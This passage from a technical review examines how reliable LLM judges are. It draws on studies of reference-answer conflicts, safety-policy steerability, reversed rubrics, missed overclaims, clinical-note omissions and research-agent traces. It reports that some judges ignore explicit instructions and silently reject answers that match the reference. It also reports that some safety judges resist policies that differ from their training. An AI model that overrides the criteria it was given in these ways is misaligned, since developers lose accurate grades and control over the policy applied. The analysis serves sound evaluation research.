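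The control is hard to interpret. On these questions, the original reference contradicts the judge's belief. A judge that always preferred its belief would do much worse with the original reference, so the gap would be strongly negative. A gap near zero means that the judges followed both references about equally well. Their beliefs may be weaker on questions where they disagree with the dataset, and the reference and the judge's own answer may also barely conflict. For example, one question asks for a word meaning separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism".

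A judge therefore doesn't always ignore a reference that conflicts with its beliefs. It seems more likely to do so when it can confidently rule the reference out. Gaps were larger when the false reference named a celebrity, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, than when it named an obscure person. They were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. A model has good evidence that Dwayne Johnson didn't play the part, but it may have no information about an obscure person.

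### Do more capable judges do better?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that the weakness persists as models become more capable. Their results support this for increases in model size. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap for Qwen-2.5 grew from 42.3 points at 7 billion parameters to 57.6 at 72 billion. For Llama 3.1, it shrank only from 48.0 points at 8 billion parameters to 41.1 at 70 billion.

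But size is only one part of capability. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on SciQ, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Reasoning was not enough by itself, though, because the smaller Qwen-3-4B still lost 40.0 points with it and 44.3 without. GPT-5, the strongest judge in the study, lost only 2.3 points on SciQ and no more than 2.8 on any dataset, so it is hard to call the problem a fundamental limitation of current judges, as the paper does. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

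Telling an ordinary model to reason first is also different from using a model trained to reason. This instruction raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random swaps, but lowered it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones. With an absurd reference, reasoning gave the judge more opportunity to detect the conflict. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was wrong, named Shere Khan instead, and marked an answer incorrect even though it matched the reference.

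*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) suggests that stronger judges might even be worse. In a version of the June 2025 paper that includes GPT-5.2, that model's accuracy was about 31 points lower when it had to answer from an implausible passage that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them. But GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not grading. Sun and colleagues graded 50 answers with GPT-4o and found a kappa of 0.79 between it and human annotators, compared with 0.90 between the annotators. If about half the answers were correct, that difference is only about three answers. In one disagreement, a chatbot had faithfully repeated a passage that recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. The GPT-5 result is better evidence about strong judges, at least for short factual questions.

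### Should a judge accept an absurd reference?

One dataset question asks how many schools the University of California has. The original reference answer is 10, and the random swap changes it to 126. A knowledgeable examiner with that answer key would suspect a misprint, and rejecting "126" might be sensible.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues reply that the judge should apply the reference, however odd it looks, because the instructions define correctness by it. That is a fair reading, but the standard instructions don't mention that the reference might conflict with the judge's knowledge. When they added a warning about this conflict and told the judge to rely only on the reference, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Unclear instructions can therefore explain about 30 per cent of the gap, but in much of the rest GPT-4o failed to follow an explicit instruction. The size of the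 gap also depends on the prompt used, and it was 74.3 points with a different prompt from earlier research.

Plausible swaps better reflect ordinary use, because a real reference is more likely to be outdated or disputed than absurd. GPT-4o's gap with plausible swaps was 22.0 points on SciQ and between 8.4 and 13.0 on the other datasets. Random swaps may be especially strange on SciQ because the procedure matches answers by type, such as person or date, and these types provide little guidance for the many SciQ answers that are common nouns, like "volcanoes".

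The test also gave judges no way to report a suspected error in the reference, because they could only mark an answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. A developer would often want a fourth option for reporting such errors, since without a report, the rejected answer looks the same as an ordinary wrong answer.

Silent rejections based on belief can do particular harm in training because they tend to affect one kind of question. In a November 2026 experiment, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) studied models trained on the verdicts of judges that had no answer key. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts then refused to answer 98 per cent of new questions of that kind. When Yue changed only those twelve verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5 to 90 per cent. The model still knew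 the capitals, since it got 94 per cent right when it couldn't say "I don't know". Its overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the problem.

### Judges that follow a wrong reference

In other experiments, judges followed the reference too readily. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested four judges in October 2026 on tool-call arguments, the values an AI agent fills in when it uses a piece of software. The judges received a reference text naming the right value, and the tester replaced only that value with a wrong one.

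On two benchmarks, when the judges were given a false reference instead of the true one, their acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 percentage points and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58. The judges scored a correct value above a wrong one in 92 to nearly 100 per cent of comparisons with the true reference, but in only 43 to 78 per cent with the false one.

The wrong values on these two benchmarks were mistakes that real models had made. On a third benchmark, a simple rule produced the wrong values, and the judges behaved differently. Without a reference, they had accepted at most 11.4 per cent of those values, so the errors were probably easy to recognise. As with the swapped answers, judges follow a reference that seems believable and resist one they can tell is wrong.

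A correct reference can mislead a judge too, if the question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues replaced the source with a reference answer in two tasks. On short questions with one right answer, balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference, 0.852 with the source text and 0.645 with neither. On news summaries, a judge with a reference summary but no article scored 0.552, slightly worse than the 0.565 it scored with neither. The reference helps on short questions partly because a right answer repeats it. A good summary may mention facts that the reference summary doesn't, and the judge can't check them without the article.

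### New words and changed safety policies

A safety policy can contradict a judge's training in the same way as a reference answer. A chatbot for journalists may need to describe violence that a general chatbot should avoid, and some countries treat alcohol as an unsafe topic. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges in June 2026. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three (Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard) were specialised safety judges. The study defines two measures:

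context-sensitivity = share of items whose verdict changes when the judge also receives information about the item

steerability = share of items whose verdict changes when the safety policy changes

Both are flip rates over all items. The added information doesn't change the correct label, so high context-sensitivity is good only if the flips correct mistakes. Alloula and colleagues therefore also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a judge catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms.

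They first tested 194 English prompts containing words or events from after July 2024, close to many of the models' training cutoffs. For example, "learn Chinese" had become an insult for athletes who play so badly that they may have to move to a team in China. Short explanations of the new terms raised the judges' F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10 per cent. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations of local terms did not consistently help, probably because most judges already knew the terms.

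Explanations from unrelated prompts hardly changed the judges' F1. Alloula and colleagues conclude that the judges are robust to irrelevant context, but some individual verdicts changed, and an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Their formula also doesn't subtract the variation between repeated runs, which occurred even at temperature 0.

The steerability test started with a policy on five topics, such as misinformation and self-harm. For most topics, the policy allowed neutral information and banned harmful content. The test then used two altered versions. Policy A treated every mention of self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. Policy B treated any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" On the multilingual prompts, the judges changed an average of 5 per cent of their verdicts, when more than 15 per cent should have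 changed. They were also about as accurate without any policy as with the original one. Agreement with human labels under a familiar policy therefore doesn't show that a judge is using the policy.

Some verdicts may have stayed the same because the judge was already wrong under the original policy. Balanced accuracy on the multilingual prompts was only 67.2 per cent under that policy. A judge that had wrongly called a neutral question unsafe would be right to keep that verdict under policy B.

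### What neutral labels changed

Alloula and colleagues then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort items into categories 1 and 2. Verdicts changed more than twice as often in response to the new policies. The effect on balanced accuracy, in per cent, was less uniform:

| Material | Policy | Labels "safe" and "unsafe" | Labels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | A | 57.5 | 68.1 |
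| Multilingual prompts | B | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual prompts with answers | A | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Multilingual prompts with answers | B | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Prompts with new terms | A | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Prompts with new terms | B | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Prompts with new terms, with answers | A | 66.8 | 69.0 |
| Prompts with new terms, with answers | B | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench | A | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| Sorry-Bench | B | 73.2 | 76.9 |

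(Sorry-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests and model responses, needed its own versions of the two policies.)

Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, usually by less than four points. In one other comparison, accuracy fell by 19 points, to about the level of guessing.

The two prompts differed in more than their labels. The neutral prompt spelled out, topic by topic, which content belonged in which category, while the safety prompt relied on the terms "low severity" and "high severity". Clearer instructions may therefore account for some of the improvement, although they made little difference under the original policy.

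An absurd policy gives cleaner evidence that the judges' training matters. Alloula and colleagues told judges to label any mention of a ball sport unsafe and everything else safe. Most judges were more than 95 per cent accurate on a set of harmless texts, some about sport. The judges then applied the policy to the multilingual prompts, none of which mentioned sport, so the correct label was always "safe". Most still did well, but Tiny Aya and the Claude models got 15 to 45 per cent wrong. A developer may want some of this resistance, since a safety judge that any instruction can switch off is easy to abuse, but it makes the judge less suitable for applying an unusual policy. Across the experiments, GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

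### Why another test found more obedient judges

Weng, Feng and Xie found much larger changes in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (May 2026). Five judges each assessed 200 records of AI agents at work under a strict policy and then a lenient one. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 32.0 per cent of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 35.0, GPT-5.6 Sol 59.0, GPT-5.4 mini 61.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 70.5. Of the 516 changed verdicts, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should under a more lenient policy.

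The lenient policy relaxed the rules in general rather than reversing the usual view of any topic, so it probably conflicted less with the judges' training. The records also included many borderline cases. In the source dataset, people's strict and lenient labels differ for about 10 per cent of records, but Weng and colleagues raised that share to half in their main sample. If the 200 records had the same mix, about half the verdicts should have changed. In that case, DeepSeek changed too many and Claude Haiku too few. The direction of the changes is not evidence of whether a judge changed the right number, because a judge that became lenient about everything would also change its verdicts only from unsafe to safe.

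Smaller policy changes had much less effect. When Weng and colleagues softened "must not" to "should avoid", the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 2.5 percentage points below to 6.1 points above the share that changed when the judges were simply rerun on the same input.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (July 2026), a benchmark for judges of images, uses a stricter measure. It pairs two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image and counts a success only if the judge is right under both, so changing the verdict is not enough.

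*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) used a more specific test. It took content that broke one or more rules in a list, deleted only those rules and checked whether the verdict changed to safe. In May 2026, Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64 per cent of cases and its reasoning version did so in 82 per cent. DynaGuard-8B, a model that specialises in applying custom rules, did so in only 36 per cent.

When Li, Zhao and Xiao deleted the whole list of rules, all three models labeled nearly everything safe. The models needed some rules to identify a violation, unlike the judges that did equally well without Alloula and colleagues' original policy. When some rules remained, the length of the list may have biased DynaGuard toward reporting a violation. One of the remaining rules may also have covered the same content, in which case "unsafe" was still the right verdict.

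### Reversing the rubric

Rubrics can conflict with a grader's habits as well as with facts. Most scoring scales use the highest number for the best answer. In November 2026, *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* reversed the numbers but kept the description of each level, then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that followed the descriptions would give the same scores after conversion. But agreement with the original scores fell by more than variation between repeat runs could explain, and GPT-4o mini had the largest fall on three benchmarks.

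Bagaria and colleagues' September 2026 study of health conversations, the source of the desired-flip rate, reversed the grading criteria. Mistral-7B rewrote one rubric point for each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations to ask for the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged the same answer under both versions.

| Verdicts under the two rubrics | Answers by Gemma | Answers by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 168 (16.8%) | 322 (32.2%) |
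| Met both | 8 (0.8%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Met neither | 824 (82.4%) | 646 (64.7%) |

Bagaria and colleagues count every unchanged verdict as a failure by the judge, but an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. Suppose the original criterion requires the answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and the reversed one requires it to advise against seeing a doctor. An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so the judge is right to fail it both times. The verdict has to change only if the new criterion is a strict negation, such as "does not recommend seeing a doctor". In nearly all the unchanged verdicts, the judge failed the answer on both criteria, so the low flip rates may be largely due to how Mistral reversed the criteria.

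The changed verdicts are not good evidence that the judge followed the new rubric either. For Gemma's answers, the judge's pass rates under the two versions were 13.3 and 5.1 per cent. If the two verdicts on each answer were unrelated, those pass rates would make them differ in 17.0 per cent of cases, which is almost exactly the observed share. For Llama's answers, the same calculation gives 32.7 per cent, and the observed share was 32.2 per cent.

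Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the rubric text alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the answers. They take this as a sign that the wording of a rubric influences the verdict. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric.

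### How much is the fault of the pairs?

Mistral-7B also wrote the same study's 493 pairs of answers, which avoid the problem of reversed criteria because the rubric stays the same. Only 37.7 per cent of these pairs gave the desired flip.

A perfect judge would produce these results only if 62 per cent of the pairs were faulty. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and acknowledge that some errors may remain. They started with 500 conversations, so they dropped at most seven pairs for any reason. By comparison, Chen and colleagues' annotators rejected 42 of 288 changing edits, which had already passed automatic checks. A model with 7 billion parameters seems unlikely to have made so few mistakes, so the inspection probably missed some.

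The judge's accuracy on single answers was about 60 per cent. If 15 per cent of the pairs contained no real difference and the judge treated their two answers alike, a rough calculation puts its accuracy on the sound pairs at about 62 per cent. If half the pairs had this fault, the figure would be about 70 per cent. Pairs in which Mistral had accidentally reversed the two answers would lower the judge's measured accuracy more. Still, faulty pairs would have to be very common for this judge to be a good one.

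Noise probably also contributed. Bagaria and colleagues ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0 and report no repeat baseline. They write that the problem is not a limitation of model capacity, but they tested only one judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was small and already old by September 2026. A much stronger judge could grade the same 493 pairs, and people could label the ones it still got wrong. That would show how many of the failures came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and how many from the pairs.

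## Do graders notice a small change that makes an answer worse?

In Bagaria and colleagues' health conversations, a small model wrote both answers in each pair, so the answers could differ in many ways besides the one being tested. A cleaner test keeps the question and the evidence fixed and changes one part of an existing answer to make it worse.

### An early test with 22 kinds of damage

*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, June 2024) presents FBI, a large set of original answers paired with edited versions. GPT-4 Turbo answered 500 prompts and then edited its answers. Of the 2,400 edited answers, 1,884 contain errors of 22 kinds, including misspellings, swapped names, wrong units and ignored instructions. The other 516 contain harmless edits. Students reviewed the damaging edits and kept only those that deserved a lower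 score.

Four of the five judges scored each answer without a reference and explained their scores. The table gives the percentage of damaged answers whose score did not fall.

| Type of task | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form writing | 57 | 61 | 74 | 77 |
| Factual questions | 54 | 73 | 84 | 87 |
| Following instructions | 57 | 54 | 75 | 74 |
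| Reasoning | 25 | 41 | 47 | 65 |

(The printed shares for Llama exceed 100 per cent for some kinds of damage, so its column uses the paper's counts of caught and missed errors instead.)

The fifth judge, Prometheus 2, is a model trained for grading. With task-specific rubrics, it gave full marks to 62 per cent of the answers that had been made factually worse, even though it had the original answers as references.

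GPT-4 Turbo missed 904 damaged answers, or 48 per cent. In 140 of those cases, the score stayed the same even though GPT-4 Turbo's explanation mentioned a mistake, as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo therefore detected some of the errors but did not penalise them.

Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple prompts work better than detailed ones for scoring single answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 51 per cent of the damage with the simple prompt above and only 33 per cent with a rubric. But it kept its score on 71 per cent of harmless edits with the simple prompt and on 96 per cent with the rubric. S + R − 1, the measure that gives zero to a grader that ignores content, is 0.22 for the simple prompt and 0.29 for the rubric. This doesn't show that the rubric is better, because the harmless-edit figures seem to include rises in score, while only falls count as catches. If half the changes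 on harmless edits were rises, counting only the falls would give the simple prompt the higher result. The rubric prompt also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction.

All five judges are obsolete, so their percentages are weak evidence about current graders. Even with the original answer as a reference, GPT-4 Turbo missed deleted facts far more often than other factual errors. It gave full marks to 36 of the 69 answers that lacked an important fact, but to only 17 of the 414 with other factual errors.

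### Claims that go beyond the evidence

FBI mixes many kinds of quality. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested a single criterion, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They used 246 harmful and 96 harmless edits, all confirmed by human annotators. S is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after a harmless edit, and R is how often it changes after a harmful one. They set each judge's cut-off so that S was at least 0.90.

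| Judge | S | R | S + R − 1 | R, wider scope | R, greater strength | Same grade on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.478 | 0.629 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.353 | 0.474 | 0.423 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.376 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.267 | 0.405 | 0.223 | 0.96 |
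| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.362 | 0.140 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.239 | 0.107 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.264 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 0.83 |

On average, the judges kept their verdict on about 95 per cent of harmless edits but changed it on only 32 per cent of harmful ones. Llama 4 Scout looks excellent in a test of stability alone, but it missed more than 90 per cent of harmful edits.

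Chen and colleagues argue that the result isn't explained by weak judges, because even Claude Haiku 4.5 missed more than 40% of the harmful edits. But Haiku is Anthropic's small model, and most of the other judges are also small or built for speed. The study shows that small or fast judges can be stable yet insensitive to harmful edits, but not how the strongest models of December 2026 would do on these sentences.

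The annotators also had an easier task than the judges. They saw the two sentences side by side, whereas the judges' verdicts came from the grades they gave to sentences. Nobody measured how often people would change their verdict if they graded the sentences separately, so we don't know how far an R of 0.32 is below human performance.

### Could noise explain the best result?

The table's last column, labelled "regrade", is the share of items that received the same grade when the judge saw the identical input again at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R and by far the lowest regrade share. It gave a different grade 59 per cent of the time with no edit, so noise may have produced its apparent sensitivity.

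Noise probably raised Haiku's R, but not by much. A changed grade affects R only if it changes the verdict at the chosen cut-off, and many don't. Haiku's verdict changed on 8.3 per cent of harmless edits, which includes changes caused by noise. If noise changes verdicts equally often on the harmful edits, it can account for at most about 8 of the 56 percentage points in Haiku's R. The S + R − 1 column subtracts each judge's rate of verdict changes on harmless edits. Haiku still leads after this subtraction, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose grades never changed on a repeat, moves ahead of Nemotron.

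This estimate could be too low if the sentences in the harmful pairs had grades closer to the cut-off, where noise changes the verdict more often. The cut-off also came from the same 96 harmless pairs that supply S, which tends to make S look slightly better than it is. Grading each unedited sentence twice and counting changes of verdict at the same cut-off would check the estimate directly, but Chen and colleagues report repeat agreement only for the grades.

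Haiku's low repeat rate would still matter to a developer who uses its grades directly, for instance as a training signal. It also contrasts with Ayyagari's finding that the same model changed only 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs on Arena-Hard. A judge can be far more consistent when it picks the better of two answers than when it scores a single sentence.

### Which overclaims did the judges miss?

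Judges detected edits that widened a claim's scope more often than edits that raised its strength, by 0.383 to 0.262. These are the results for each kind of edit:

| Edit | What it does | R |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier (scope) | "some" becomes "all" | 0.445 |
| New domain (scope) | Extends the claim to a neighbouring field | 0.445 |
| Condition removed (strength) | Drops the circumstances of the observation | 0.379 |
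| General tense (scope) | Turns one observation into a standing fact | 0.358 |
| Wider population (scope) | Covers more people or things | 0.299 |
| Intensifier added (strength) | Inserts a word such as "substantially" | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed (strength) | "may reduce" becomes "reduces" | 0.210 |

Before the test, Chen and colleagues predicted that changes in strength would be harder to notice because a deleted hedge leaves no trace in the sentence. The results only partly fit this explanation. Judges missed added intensifiers nearly as often as deleted hedges, although the added word is visible. They also caught removed conditions more often than two of the four scope edits, even though removing a condition leaves no added word to notice.

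The classification of edits may be part of the problem. Deleting "in dry soils" from "the fertiliser works in dry soils" makes the claim cover all soils, which sounds like a change of scope. Counting removed conditions as scope edits instead of strength edits would leave the scope average at about 0.38, lower the strength average to 0.22 and widen the gap from 0.12 to 0.16. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping edits by whether they change explicit scope or a word of certainty or degree explains more of the variation between edits than their own grouping does. The safest conclusion is therefore that these judges were poor at noticing changes to the particular words "may" and "substantially".

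The gap between scope and strength is unlikely to be chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.052 to 0.189. The gap was 0.125 on the 217 pairs where all three annotators agreed. But it is much smaller than the 0.33 Chen and colleagues predicted, and the interval includes values below 0.10, the level at which they had said they would consider the idea refuted. They report a gap in the same direction for all seven judges, but it is only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout.

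They also state in the abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways when a model is told to write accurately, but they had not run that experiment.

### Was it the length?

Judges might simply react to the larger edits. Chen and colleagues made three checks:

1. They compared the size of the edits. The median change in length was 5.0 per cent for scope edits and 5.3 per cent for strength edits, so size alone can't explain the gap.
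2. They compared the direction. Scope edits usually lengthened the sentence and strength edits usually shortened it. Across all graded sentences, longer ones received slightly better grades, with correlations between 0.025 and 0.114. This preference should make judges more forgiving of the longer scope edits, and so shrink the gap.
3. They separated the pairs by direction. The gap was 0.149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and 0.073 among those that shortened it, and six of the seven judges showed it in each group.

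They conclude that the true gap is at least 0.121, but the third check doesn't support that. If a preference for longer sentences had been hiding part of the gap, comparing edits of the same direction should have revealed a larger one. Instead, the average gap across the two groups, which are about equal in size, is about 0.11. So 0.121 is an estimate and not a lower limit, though the checks do make it unlikely that length created the whole difference.

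### Facts that are missing from the answer

Some doctors use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note, and a judge then compares the note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether judges notice when a note leaves something out, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. FBI's tests with deleted facts had pointed to this weakness, and the new study examined it much more closely.

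They first looked for accurate notes to make worse, but all 98 clinician-written reference notes they audited from two public collections differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore extracted a list of facts from each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and removed, added or altered one fact at a time. Removal was difficult because the notes repeated facts, and only 71 of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact passed verification.

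The main test has 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact and 112 undamaged notes. A GPT-family model judged them in eight ways, without reasoning first. The table gives the share of pairs in which the damaged note scored lower, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| What the judge had to check | Form of answer | Number of calls | Added or altered fact | Omitted fact |
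|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the transcript | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support in the transcript | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support in the transcript | Score from 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support in the transcript | Score from 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
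| Support and completeness | Score from 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | Score from 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

In the first four designs, the judge was told only to check whether the transcript supports what the note contains. A note that leaves out an allergy can still pass that check, so an omission is harmless under those instructions and 0.500 is the right result. In the last four, the judge was told to look for missing information and still scored only 0.539 to 0.634, which is evidence that judges miss omissions.

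Another 57 of the omissions are debatable because the note states the same fact again elsewhere. The best design scored 0.526 on these, 0.607 when only a fragment of the fact remained and 0.690 when nothing did. Excluding the 57 restated facts raises its overall score from 0.634 to about 0.66. Fox and colleagues reply that the surviving statement usually sits under a different heading, where a hurried reader may not look. That is a fair complaint about the note's structure, but a judge asked about missing facts could reasonably decide that the fact is not missing.

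The best design reached only 0.683 even on omissions that the study graded critical. So the result also isn't explained by judges ignoring small details that a concise note can rightly omit.

In use, a judge sees one note and has no undamaged version to compare it with. The best scoring design flagged 8.3 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of the undamaged notes, so it could barely tell them apart. This part of the finding depends on the model. A Gemini-family judge flagged about 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and no more than 3.6 per cent of the undamaged ones, although it too was far better at detecting added and altered facts than omissions.

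### Why absence is harder, and what helped

A judge can check an invented symptom against the transcript, but to notice a missing one it has to work out what the note should have contained. Fox and colleagues connect this to *AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test in which language models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions but bad at finding deletions, and they improved when a marker showed where text had been cut. One proposed reason is that a model's attention mechanism works by matching pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to match. Real notes can't be marked this way, because placing a marker requires knowing what is missing.

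Firmer instructions helped only a little. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised one ordinary judge's detection rate from 13.1 to 25.6 per cent. The judge gave false alarms on 12.1 per cent of undamaged notes with or without the instruction. Automatic prompt optimisation produced no gain that held up on new consultations.

Splitting the question up worked better. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note. Another call removes doubtful facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether the note contains each remaining fact, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is missing. A second method puts a similar procedure into one prompt and gives the model room to reason.

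| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Undamaged notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
| One prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.046 |

A further experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of checking each item. On 131 omissions that no optimisation had used, an ordinary judge scored 0.570. It scored 0.634 when its prompt included the list of facts but it still gave one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which decided separately whether each fact was present or absent, scored 0.786. The list seems to account for about a third of the gain. The 0.634 comes from a single run, but it is higher than all three runs of the ordinary judge without the list, which ranged from 0.508 to 0.603.

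More reasoning alone raised the ordinary judge's score from 0.570 to 0.670. It also improved detection of added and altered facts, so the imbalance remained.

The way the program combines its decisions also affects whether it catches a small fault. A note missing one fact out of about 38 has nearly the same average as a complete note (0.929 against 0.953). When Fox and colleagues set a threshold on this average, they caught 7.6 per cent of omissions, with false alarms on 2.1 per cent of undamaged notes. When they instead flagged any absent critical fact, they caught 20.6 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, using the same decisions. A grader may therefore detect a small fault but still miss it in the final score, because that score averages many judgments.

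The pipeline may have an advantage because it starts from a list of facts, as did the construction of the test set. A cruder fact-checking recipe with different prompts gave similar results in the paired comparison, which suggests that this resemblance isn't the whole explanation. A doctor who reviewed ten disagreements without knowing which method was which sided with the pipeline every time, but the doctor was one of the paper's authors.

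Both methods still miss most omissions, and the pipeline caught none of the 57 where the omitted fact still appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline's coverage score is poor at detecting invented facts (0.661), because an invention doesn't remove anything from the list, so a developer would also need an ordinary judge. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, false alarms rose to 22.4 per cent for the pipeline and 44.2 per cent for the single prompt. Some of those alarms may have been correct, since real notes often have several gaps. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold on these notes, it flagged 32.2 per cent of the notes with a known omission and 5.2 per cent of the others.

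### One bad step in a long piece of research

A fault is also easy to miss when the material is long. *Time to REFLECT* tested this in May 2026 with research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. Each of its 472 pairs consists of an original and an edited version in which one step of the agent's work or one passage of the report was made worse. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the edited version, absent from the original at that point, and not accompanied by another major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

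Fourteen judges scored the original and the damaged version separately. The table shows, for each of five judges, the percentage of cases in which the original got a higher score.

| Damaged part | Examples of damage | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Repeated searches, invented evidence | 140 | 26.4 | 37.1 | 19.3 | 24.1 | 45.7 |
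| Use of tools | Wrong tool, dropped condition, wrong source | 132 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 53.0 | 28.0 | 27.3 |
| Final report | False fact, missing evidence, incoherence | 200 | 47.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 | 46.5 |

These judges are much stronger than most of those in the study of scientific sentences, so weak models alone can't explain the misses. The kind of fault made a large difference. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases in which the agent chose the wrong tool, but only 37 per cent of those in which the agent cited a source that didn't support its claim or stated something no source contained.

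A tie counts as a failure, so Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy of 19 per cent doesn't mean that it preferred the damaged version 81 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, probably because it gave both versions the same score.

Ties also distort the ranking, because they penalise a steady judge more than an erratic one. For reasoning, each score is the average of four ratings from 1 to 5. A program that chose all four ratings at random would rarely produce a tie and would be right about 45 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, the best judge in that row, got almost exactly the same result, so its accuracy alone doesn't show whether it was guessing. Separate counts of ties and reversals, along with repeat scores on the original, would show which judges detected the damage.

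Judges did better when they saw only the work up to the damaged step and then rated that step. On reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 37.1 to 55.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1 to 55.4. Part of this gain comes from the tester knowing which step to show. A developer would have to grade every step, and the accuracy figures don't include false alarms on undamaged steps. But judges were better at noticing shallow reflection, or a report that had drifted off its topic, when they saw the whole piece.

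Accuracy fell further when the judge had to score the original higher than every one of four to seven damaged versions. Developers face this situation when they generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one.

### Answers that contradict a picture, and training on damaged pairs

Damaged answers can also serve as training material, as in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (June 2026), which studies judges that see images. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the study makes minimal edits to answers so that they misreport what an image shows, and identifies judges that fail to lower their scores. It then uses reward modelling to try to correct this. Lee and colleagues had found in April 2026 that many judges barely reacted when the tester replaced the image. Editing the answer shows the same neglect of the image in a more common situation, since chatbots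 often misdescribe pictures and users rarely submit the wrong one.

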